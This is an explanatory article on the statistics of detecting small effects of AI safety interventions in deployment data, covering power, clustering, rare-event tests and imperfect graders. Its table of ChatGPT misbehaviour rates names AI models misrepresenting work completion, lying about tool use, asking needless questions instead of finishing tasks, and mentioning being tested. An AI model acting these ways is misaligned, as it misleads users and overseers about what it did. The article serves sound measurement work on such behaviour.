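# Measuring small effects of safety interventions in noisy deployment data

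## What a safety intervention changes and why the change is hard to see

A safety intervention is a change to a deployed AI system meant to make harmful behaviour or outcomes less frequent. Examples include new training, a classifier that screens messages, a warning, a crisis-line number, and a rule that sends certain conversations to a more cautious model. To find out whether an intervention worked, a company usually computes a deployment metric from its records of real use, such as unsafe responses per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one assistant response. Many interventions barely change these metrics because the harms are already rare, and small changes are hard to detect because usage also varies for reasons unrelated to safety.

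In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model answers people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company trained the model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point the user towards professional care. OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It estimates that replies that fell short of its standard in conversations about suicide and self-harm became 65 per cent less frequent, but this estimate covers all the changes together and does not separate their effects.

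For the people in those conversations, this is a large change. But signs of suicidal thinking appear in only about 0.05 per cent of messages, so a safeguard that rewrote every reply to them would leave 99.95 per cent of the traffic unchanged. User ratings or complaints averaged over all of ChatGPT would hardly change. Counting the bad replies directly avoids this averaging, but the counts are very small, and OpenAI warns that with events this rare, even slight differences in method can change the published figures considerably.

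### From intervention to harm

A safety intervention reduces harm by changing what the model writes, which affects what the user does and, in turn, whether somebody gets hurt. The company sees less of each step than of the one before.

Sometimes a safety intervention changes nothing because the safeguard does not act. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users under 18 that is meant to notify parents of dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 test prompts, some from before the launch and some from after it. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no alert arrived. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI disputed the finding because linking accounts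 and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI could settle the question from its own logs, but outsiders have to infer the answer from a small number of accounts.

The model's reply is the link in the chain that a company observes best, because it can store conversations and have a person or another model grade the replies. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI reports using language models as graders. Its main metric, "not_unsafe", measures whether a reply avoids everything the relevant policy forbids, and a reply can do that without being good. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress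 but frequently failed to refer the user to help. The same safeguard could therefore score well on a metric for recognizing distress and poorly on a metric for referral.

After a safety intervention, the company can see that a chat ended, but not why. Geo News reports that users paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, a figure OpenAI offered as a sign that its measures were working. But we don't know how many similar chats would have stopped in the same five minutes without a reminder. If nearly half would have, the reminder had no effect on whether they stopped.

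The harm mostly happens where the company can't see it. Suicide-prevention experts regard human connection as critical, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and OpenAI has added an optional feature, Trusted Contact, meant to put a struggling user in touch with someone they trust. OpenAI can count the users who turn it on, but it ordinarily can't learn whether the friend called or what would have happened if nobody had.

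Published results therefore mostly measure the model's replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can consult in later conversations, and supports them with internal tests of the model's answers. It does not report outcomes for users. This gap matters because effects usually shrink between the reply and the user's outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 better replies lead 100 more people to call a helpline, and that five of those people avoid an injury. A measure of replies would capture 1,000 changes, but the injury count would fall by only five, and that count would also include every injury that had some other cause.

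### A worked example

Small counts make a change hard to measure even at the best-observed link. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that samples of ChatGPT traffic contained 5.0 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 and 3.7 under the later GPT-5.4. The two models differ in many ways, but their rates can illustrate a hypothetical experiment in which one safeguard causes the whole drop. The base rate, meaning how often the harm occurs without the intervention, is then 5 per 100,000 turns.

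The developer randomly assigns each user to a control arm, which keeps the old system, or a treatment arm, which gets the safeguard. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything else, including the users' ages, problems and habits, so any systematic difference between them comes from the safeguard. If each arm produces a million turns, the developer should expect about 50 unsafe replies in the control arm and 37 in the treatment arm.

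The observed counts will usually differ from the expected 50 events in the control arm and 37 in the treatment arm. If the developer could rerun the experiment, the control arm might produce 44 events one time and 58 the next. Variance measures how widely a quantity varies, and for rare events that occur independently, the variance of a count is roughly equal to the expected count. Its square root gives the typical deviation, which is about 7 events for the control arm and 6 for the treatment arm. When one count is subtracted from the other, their variances add to 87, and the square root of 87 is 9.3. This is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated effect and the true one, and it is large compared with the 13 events the safeguard prevents.

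A 95 per cent confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate; over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. If the counts come out exactly as expected, the interval here stretches from 31 fewer unsafe replies to 5 more. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant. The convention exists to limit false positives, cases in which a test announces an effect that does not exist, to 5 per cent of the tests of useless interventions. (With graders, the same phrase means a harmless reply that the grader labels harmful.)

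Guarding against false positives makes a test more likely to miss real effects. Statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, is about 29 per cent in this experiment. A developer whose safeguard removes a quarter of the unsafe replies would therefore fail to detect the effect in about seven experiments out of ten. In the other three, the developer would overestimate it, because only an observed fall of 18 events or more counts as significant and the true fall is 13. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a study of this size would detect with 80 per cent power, is a fall of about 24 events, nearly half of the total.

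The same result can sound large or small depending on how a company states it. The imaginary safeguard prevents 1.3 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns, which is 26 per cent of them. Multiplying the first figure, the absolute effect, by the traffic gives the number of unsafe replies prevented, which is 13,000 for every billion turns. The second, the relative effect, is the share of the problem that the safeguard removes, and it is hard to interpret without a base rate. In its 2026 announcement, which covers new training as well as safety summaries, OpenAI reports that the updates together improved safe responses within single long test conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50 per cent. That could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. Its 2025 announcement gives both rates. On a set of hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met the company's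 standard rose from 77 to 91 per cent. That is a gain of 14 percentage points, or 18 per cent more good replies, or 61 per cent fewer bad ones.

### Where the noise comes from

The worked example is too optimistic because it includes only chance variation and assumes that unsafe replies occur independently of one another. In practice, most users will never encounter the harm, while a few return to the same dangerous subject day after day. If the 50 events in the control arm came from about ten people with five events each, the typical deviation of the count would be about 16 instead of 7, because adding or removing one such person changes an arm's total by five.

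Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list seasonal patterns, world events and new applications among the causes. They compared how much misbehaviour rates moved while a single model was in service with how much they moved from one model to the next. For the median category, rates moved more during a single model's service, but for the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. The researchers point out that changes in usage do not explain all of the movement during a model's service, since OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) in those periods.

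Labelling errors also make the change hard to see. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether replies to people in distress were desirable, so many replies have no settled correct label. Because unsafe replies are rare, even a low rate of false positives can distort the result. A grader that wrongly flagged 5 harmless replies in every 100,000 would add about 50 spurious events to each arm of the example. The safeguard would then appear to cut unsafe replies by 13 per cent instead of 26, and the standard error would grow by almost half.

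There are four kinds of evidence about a safeguard's effect, and this noise affects each differently. Theory about how the intervention works can often give the direction of an effect but seldom its size. A live experiment randomly assigns real users to arms over the same period, so seasons and news events affect both arms alike. Before-and-after observation compares the metric on either side of a launch, as OpenAI did for its 65 per cent estimate, but cannot separate the intervention's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. Replay, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, takes real past conversations up to a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. This holds usage fixed but cannot show how the user would have reacted.

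### "No effect found" and "no effect"

An experiment with 29 per cent power will usually find no significant difference from the safeguard. Taking that result to mean that the safeguard made no difference is a mistake long familiar in medicine. Moher (1994) found that most randomised trials with negative results were too small to detect a relative difference of 25 or even 50 per cent. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference that its investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for cure rates as much as 20 percentage points apart.

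Treating an inconclusive trial as evidence of no effect can lead to deaths. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, showed a significant benefit on their own, but the pooled results of all 24 showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland attribute the long delay in recognising streptokinase's value to the inconclusive single trials.

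Evidence that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter, requires a different test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence testing, among other methods. The investigator decides in advance on the smallest important effect in each direction, then checks whether a 90 per cent confidence interval lies wholly inside those limits. If it does, the data rule out an effect that large.

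The test is hard to pass for the imaginary safeguard. Suppose the developer would care about any change of 10 per cent or more, which is 5 events in 50, and both arms finish with 50 events. The 90 per cent interval still runs from about 16 fewer events to 16 more, so the tie is compatible with a safeguard that prevents nearly a third of unsafe replies. Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two specific hypotheses predict the data. The tie is about three times as likely if the safeguard does nothing as if it cuts the rate by 26 per cent, but one proposed standard requires a ratio of eight for even moderately strong evidence.

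The interval extends just as far in the harmful direction. If a developer replaces a model and finds no significant increase in unsafe replies in a comparison of this size, they still haven't ruled out an increase of nearly a third, so they can't conclude that the new model is equally safe.

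## How many cases it takes to detect a small effect

The imaginary experiment with a million turns in each arm had only a 29 per cent chance of detecting a safeguard that cut unsafe replies about self-harm from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 turns. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the developer would need about four million turns per arm. This number comes from a short formula that uses only the two rates.

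### The formula

Suppose each arm contains n independent graded turns, and the true rate of unsafe replies is p1 in the control arm and p2 in the treatment arm. The observed rate in an arm with true rate p has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is almost exactly p/n when unsafe replies are rare. The variances of the two arms add, so the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is about the square root of (p1 + p2)/n.

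A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level announces an effect only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold half the time, and power would be only 50 per cent. In 80 per cent of experiments, the estimate comes out no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 80 per cent power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size per arm:

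n = 7.85 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80 (before rounding), and it depends on how strict the developer wants to be. For 90 per cent power it rises to 10.5. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, it drops to 6.2. The sum p1 + p2 represents the noise, since a higher rate brings more chance variation in the count. The difference p1 − p2 is the effect, and because the formula squares it, small effects require very large samples. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives the general rule that detecting half the effect requires four times the sample. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a version for any metric, which is 16 times the variance of one observation divided by the square of the effect. The 16 is 7.85 doubled, because there are two arms,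 and then rounded up.

### Why events matter more than users

If a safeguard removes a share d of the harm, then p2 = p1(1 − d). Substituting this into the formula and multiplying n by p1 gives the number of events the developer should expect in the control arm:

control-arm events = 7.85 × (2 − d) / d²

Detecting a halving in the rate of a rare harm takes about 47 control-arm events, a 10 per cent fall takes about 1,500, and a 1 per cent fall takes about 156,000. These numbers are the same whether the harm occurs once in a thousand turns or once in a million. The base rate affects only how many turns the developer has to grade to find that many events.

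Researchers in other fields have found similar numbers. In *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook*, Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain (2018) calculated that an advertiser needs 1,352 purchases in the control group to detect a 10 per cent rise in sales, and 124,459 to detect a 1 per cent rise. Their figures are lower mainly because they used a one-sided test. *The feasibility of pragmatic influenza vaccine randomized controlled real-world trials* concerns trials in Denmark and England that would compare vaccines. To detect a 10 per cent advantage, a trial of 200,000 people would need an outcome that affects at least 1.5 per cent of them, or 1,500 cases in a control group of 100,000.

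Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, proved a related result for tests of whether a rare outcome is connected to another variable. In one illustration, they held the number of events at 100 while increasing the total sample from 200 to 2,000, and power levelled off well below 100 per cent. When events instead made up half of the sample at every size, power quickly approached 100 per cent. Similarly, a developer gains almost nothing by adding a million users who never discuss self-harm.

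Some vaccine trials run until a set number of cases have occurred. In *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus*, the main analysis of each vaccine begins when 150 people across the vaccine and control arms have caught the disease, however many people have enrolled by then. A developer could also run a safety experiment until it reaches a set number of cases, which would avoid the need to guess the base rate correctly in advance.

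Equal arms use a given number of turns most efficiently, but a developer may not want to withhold a safeguard from half of its users. With unequal arms, the variance of the difference is p1 divided by the number of control turns, plus p2 divided by the number of treatment turns. Enlarging the treatment arm shrinks only the second term. Even with an unlimited treatment arm, detecting a 10 per cent fall would take about 785 events in the control arm, a little over half as many as that arm needs when the arms are equal.

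### What the published rates imply

Williams and colleagues provide the base rates needed to apply the formula to a real product. The table shows how many times per 100,000 turns each kind of misbehaviour occurred in samples of ChatGPT traffic, according to a model that graded the replies. The last column applies the formula above to the GPT-5.4 rate. A dash means Williams and colleagues give no rate for that model in their tables.

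| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Turns per arm to detect a 10 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | – | – | 267.7 | 322.3 | 460,000 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | – | – | 256.0 | 259.1 | 580,000 |
| Concealing uncertainty | – | – | 244.0 | 246.8 | 600,000 |
| Lying about tools | – | – | 65.0 | 206.8 | 720,000 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 1.4 million |
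| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 2.4 million |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 3.8 million |
| Calculator hacking | – | – | 11.0 | 35.2 | 4.2 million |
| Claiming real-world experiences | – | – | 49.0 | 34.5 | 4.3 million |
| Emotional reliance | – | – | 12.6 | 32.1 | 4.6 million |
| Confirmation hacking | – | – | 45.0 | 17.6 | 8.5 million |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 9.4 million |
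| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 11 million |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 12 million |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13 million |
| Claiming background work | – | – | 16.0 | 8.3 | 18 million |
| Mental health | – | – | 3.5 | 5.2 | 29 million |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 32 million |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 40 million |
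| Evaluation awareness | – | – | 10.3 | 2.2 | 68 million |

In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. In confirmation hacking, it asks needless questions instead of finishing the task. The mental health row counts replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Evaluation awareness, which is not itself a harm, means the model's written reasoning mentions being in a test.

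At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, roughly that of the self-harm and mental health rows, detecting a 10 per cent fall takes about 30 million graded turns per arm, and detecting a halving takes about 940,000. At 110 per 100,000, the rate for sexual content, detecting a 10 per cent fall takes about 1.4 million. In every row, detecting a halving takes about a thirtieth as many turns as detecting a 10 per cent fall.

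A large service may produce 60 million turns quickly, but the developer can count an unsafe reply only if a person or an automated system grades it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from all four models, with one graded turn in each. Their largest sample, for GPT-5.4, had about 700,000 conversations. With that many in each arm of an experiment, the developer could reliably detect a 10 per cent fall in only the top three of the table's 20 categories, but could detect a halving in 16 of them.

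The base rate can also change between planning and launch. A developer who used GPT-5.2's extremism rate would have planned for about 186 million turns per arm, nearly six times the number needed at GPT-5.4's rate. For lying about tools, the planned number would have been about three times too large.

The table uses relative effects, and absolute effects produce a different ranking. Rare harms need large samples because there are few events to count, but the same absolute reduction can be even harder to detect in a common harm. Suppose a safeguard prevents one unsafe reply in every 100,000 turns. If it lowers the self-harm rate from 5 to 4 per 100,000, the developer needs about 7 million turns per arm to detect the change. If it lowers the sexual-content rate from 110 to 109, the developer needs about 170 million, because the count of a more common harm varies more by chance.

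### Turns from the same user

All of these numbers are valid only if turns are independent, but most experiments assign whole users to an arm, and a few users can account for many of the unsafe replies.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

m is the number of turns per user, and r is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if a user's turns are no more alike than turns from different users and 1 if they are all the same. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one user's m turns. That variance is m times the variance of a single turn, as it would be if the turns were independent, plus a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns. Each covariance is r times the variance of a single turn.

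With 20 turns per user and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so a million turns from 50,000 users carry about as much information as 345,000 independent turns. Detecting a 10 per cent fall from a base rate of 5 per 100,000 then takes 87 million turns per arm instead of 30 million, and about 4,300 control-arm events instead of 1,500.

For a rare harm, even a correlation of 0.1 means that events are strongly concentrated. If one reply to a user is unsafe, any other reply to that user has about a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe too, compared with 0.005 per cent for a random turn. On average, an unsafe reply goes to a user who received 2.9 unsafe replies in the data, which is why the factor is 2.9.

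The formula also implies that one user's turns are never worth more than 1/r independent turns, however large m gets. In this example, that limit is 10. Twenty turns are worth about 7 independent turns, and a hundred are worth about 9. Keeping the same people in an experiment for longer therefore helps much less than recruiting new ones.

Ignoring the correlation can make a planned test far too short. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe an experiment for which the standard formula gave a duration of one week on 10 per cent of daily traffic. Once they allowed for correlation, it needed four weeks. They use the Delta method, which reduces each user's data to a count of events and a count of sessions, and estimates the noise from how these counts vary across users. A developer can do this before the experiment with old logs, if the logs cover the same length of time as the planned test.

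Clustering affects the analysis as well as the plan. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. The calculation estimates the correlation within clusters from the results. It treats a cluster as a single observation if its answers always agree, and gives the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. Analysts who ignore clustering report intervals that are too narrow and may mistake noise for an effect.

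### When there are only a few events

The sample-size formula also relies on the normal approximation, which treats the observed difference as following a bell curve. The approximation works well for counts in the hundreds. But a count with an expected value of 3 can't fall below zero and sometimes reaches 7, so its distribution is lopsided.

Suppose the control arm has four unsafe replies and the treatment arm has none. If the safeguard does nothing and the arms are equal in size, each unsafe reply is equally likely to occur in either arm. The chance that all four occur in the same arm is then one in eight, the same as the chance that four coin tosses all match. Yet the difference appears significant, because the estimate is 4 and its standard error is the square root of 4, or 2, which puts it 2 standard errors from zero.

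The coin-toss calculation is an exact test. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) sets out the general version. If two processes produce events independently at the same rate, then, given the total number of events, the number from one process follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of heads is that process's share of the observation time, or here its share of the graded turns. The test doesn't require knowing the base rate. *Typhoid Vaccine Acceleration Consortium Malawi* describes a vaccine trial that uses the same idea, testing whether vaccinated children account for less than half of the typhoid cases.

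With equal arms and a two-sided 5 per cent test, the smallest significant result is six events in one arm and none in the other. Even a safeguard that eliminated the harm would go undetected if the control arm produced only five events. For an 80 per cent chance of at least six events in the control arm, the expected number there must be about eight.

The exact test also applies to the self-harm rates in the table. Judging by the sample sizes, the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are based on only about 10 and 26 unsafe replies, respectively. GPT-5.2 accounts for about two-ninths of the graded turns, so if the two models were equally safe, it should account for about 8 of the 36 unsafe replies. It would still have 10 or more about 27 per cent of the time. These samples alone therefore can't show that GPT-5.4 is safer in this respect.

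The normal approximation can fail even with a large number of users. *t-Testing the Waters* (Jeunen, 2025) used records of 50 kinds of event from about 2 million users of an app and repeatedly split the users at random into two groups. Both groups had used the same product, so a valid test should have found a significant difference in only 5 per cent of the splits, and its p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance) should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values were evenly spread for most events but not for several others, even with about a million users per group. The test tended to do worse on rare events, though rarity did not fully predict which events failed. A developer can run the same check on its own logs before trusting a standard test.

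Intervals for a single rate have the same weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated model evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, wider than necessary.

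### When there are no events

If the count is zero, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved that the harm never happens. The rule of three instead puts the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the harm's rate at about 3/n, if the harm has not occurred in n cases and n is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

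The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases. If the true rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a rate above about 3/n would produce at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

To show that a harm occurs less than 5 times in 100,000 turns, a developer would therefore need about 60,000 turns with no events. Many safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all of them could still fail on up to 0.57 per cent of similar requests, or 570 per 100,000. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would get a perfect score 59 per cent of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if the requests were clustered. If they came in families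 of 25 variations on a theme, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's design effect of 3.4 would make the 520 requests only as informative as about 150 independent ones.

Showing that one failure rate is below a limit takes much less data than comparing two rates. Kaur calculates that 299 requests without a failure are enough to show that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time, but detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes 4,670 requests for each model.

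The rule of three can also mislead a developer who uses it to compare systems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule gives a pessimistic limit, so comparisons that mix it with ordinary estimates are incoherent. Suppose an old model gave 3 unsafe replies in 100,000 turns and a new one gave none in 50,000. The old model's estimated rate is 3 per 100,000, while the rule of three gives the new model a limit of 6 per 100,000, so the model with no unsafe replies looks twice as dangerous. An exact test avoids this mistake by treating both models alike. If they were equally safe, all three unsafe replies would come from the old model about 30 per cent of the time, so the data provide very little evidence about which one is safer.

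## Counting rare harms with imperfect graders

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the developer labels every reply correctly, which no grader does. When a harm is rare, a grader that correctly labels 99.9 per cent of harmless replies can still flag far more harmless replies than harmful ones. An experiment that relies on such a grader may need to be 15 times as large.

### How developers label conversations

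A developer usually starts with a random sample of conversations and a written taxonomy. OpenAI describes its taxonomies as detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations and to what good and bad replies look like. A model grader applies the taxonomy to each sampled reply, and people check some of the results. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies in 19 categories and based its real-world rates on at least about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations per model.

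OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a grader that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends it where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, as is usual with rare harms. But editing the policy can redefine a harm and so change its measured rate. During an experiment, the developer should keep the harm definitions and the grader fixed, or regrade both arms after any change.

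Human labels are the usual standard for judging a grader, but people disagree too. In OpenAI's 2025 mental health review, psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies from serious situations and agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. If every reply had a correct label and the clinicians made independent mistakes equally often in both directions, each would be wrong about 13 to 18 per cent of the time. Agreement would be much higher on random traffic because most of those replies have nothing to do with distress.

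### What a low error rate does to a rare harm

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe. Precision also depends on how common the harm is, so a grader with fixed sensitivity and specificity can have high precision on one set of conversations and low precision on another.

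Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. A safeguard then cuts unsafe replies by 20 per cent. With 10 million turns in each arm, the developer should expect these counts:

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 1,000 | 800 |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 900 | 720 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
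| All flags | 10,899 | 10,719 |

Only about 8 per cent of the flags in the control arm identify actual harm. The safeguard removes a fifth of the harm, but the number of flags falls by less than 2 per cent because the number of false alarms does not change. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives because a system that produced fewer would miss too many unsafe conversations.

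The false alarms also add noise. For 80 per cent power, the sample-size formula gives about 3.5 million turns per arm with a perfect grader, but about 52 million with the flagged rates of 109.0 and 107.2 per 100,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other graders, with precision measured in the control arm.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Turns per arm to detect the 20 per cent fall |
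|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.5 million |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 3.9 million |
| 90% | 99.99% | 47% | 8.8 million |
| 100% | 99.9% | 9% | 43 million |
| 90% | 99.9% | 8% | 52 million |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | about 500 million |

Missing a tenth of the unsafe replies does very little harm to the measurement. A developer whose grader catches 90 per cent of unsafe replies and correctly passes 99.9 per cent of safe ones would gain far more from removing nine-tenths of its false alarms than from catching every unsafe reply.

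A developer who tests a grader only on difficult conversations may not notice the problem. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 model gave unsafe replies 19.5 per cent of the time on a deliberately hard test set about self-harm instructions. With harm that common, more than 99 per cent of the same grader's flags would be correct, compared with less than 10 per cent on real traffic.

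### Correcting the rate with known error rates

If the developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. Flags come from unsafe replies that the grader catches and harmless replies that it wrongly flags, so:

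flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, subtracting 0.001 from 0.00109 removes the expected false alarms and leaves a numerator of 0.00009. Dividing by the denominator, 0.899, makes up for the unsafe replies the grader missed and gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

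*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the grader does better than chance. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. For a rare harm, the numerator is usually the bigger problem, because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the developer believed the specificity was 99.91 per cent instead of 99.9, the estimated harm would double. At 99.89 per cent, the estimate would be negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. Using 80 per cent instead of 90 would make the estimate about 13 per cent too high.

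The developer has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled. A hundred known unsafe replies are enough to estimate the sensitivity with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Specificity requires far more labels. People would have to label about 12 million harmless replies to keep the standard error added by its uncertainty within a tenth of the true rate. With that many labels, the developer would hardly need the grader, because a random sample of 12 million labelled replies would contain about 1,200 unsafe ones, and counting them would give the rate with a standard error of about 3 per cent of its value.

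*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that allocating human labels well shortens the confidence interval. In the example, the best allocation is about a thousand harmless replies for every unsafe one, so the total number of labels needed is still very large.

Published calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 3.2 per cent, and the study sets any estimate to zero if the model's raw rate is below that. A calibration set this small can work for something fairly common, but it could not support an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Even if the model had classified all 94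 dissimilar pairs correctly, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent by the rule of three.

The study's confidence intervals account for uncertainty in the calibration. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program randomly resampled the papers, drew values for sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the 164 labels, and applied the formula. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. A developer could do the same by resampling users instead of papers, which would also account for the same person receiving several unsafe replies.

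No correction can help when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial AI agent that handles multi-turn transactions. In one batch, the grader flagged no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the specificity. Across the study, the grader recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. That fraction can't go into the formula, which uses the share of defective turns that the grader catches, because a common pattern may account for many turns.

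A randomised experiment can avoid much of the difficulty with specificity. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both arms, the false alarms cancel when the developer subtracts one arm's flagged rate from the other's. The true difference is then the flagged difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, a difference of 1.8 flags per 100,000 becomes the correct 2 unsafe replies per 100,000. But the division enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so the experiment still needs 52 million turns per arm.

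### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels a very large sample, and people label a random subset of the same traffic. The developer starts with the rate that the people found and adjusts it according to whether the subset happened to contain unusually many or few flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for a later version, PPI++:

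estimated rate = human rate in subset + λ × (flagged rate in full sample − flagged rate in subset)

If the subset contains too many flags by chance, it probably also contains too many unsafe replies, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. λ sets how strongly the developer relies on the grader. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The original method sets λ to 1, and PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance. In the example, the best value is about 0.083, almost exactly the grader's precision, because 100 surplus flags imply only about 8 surplus unsafe replies.

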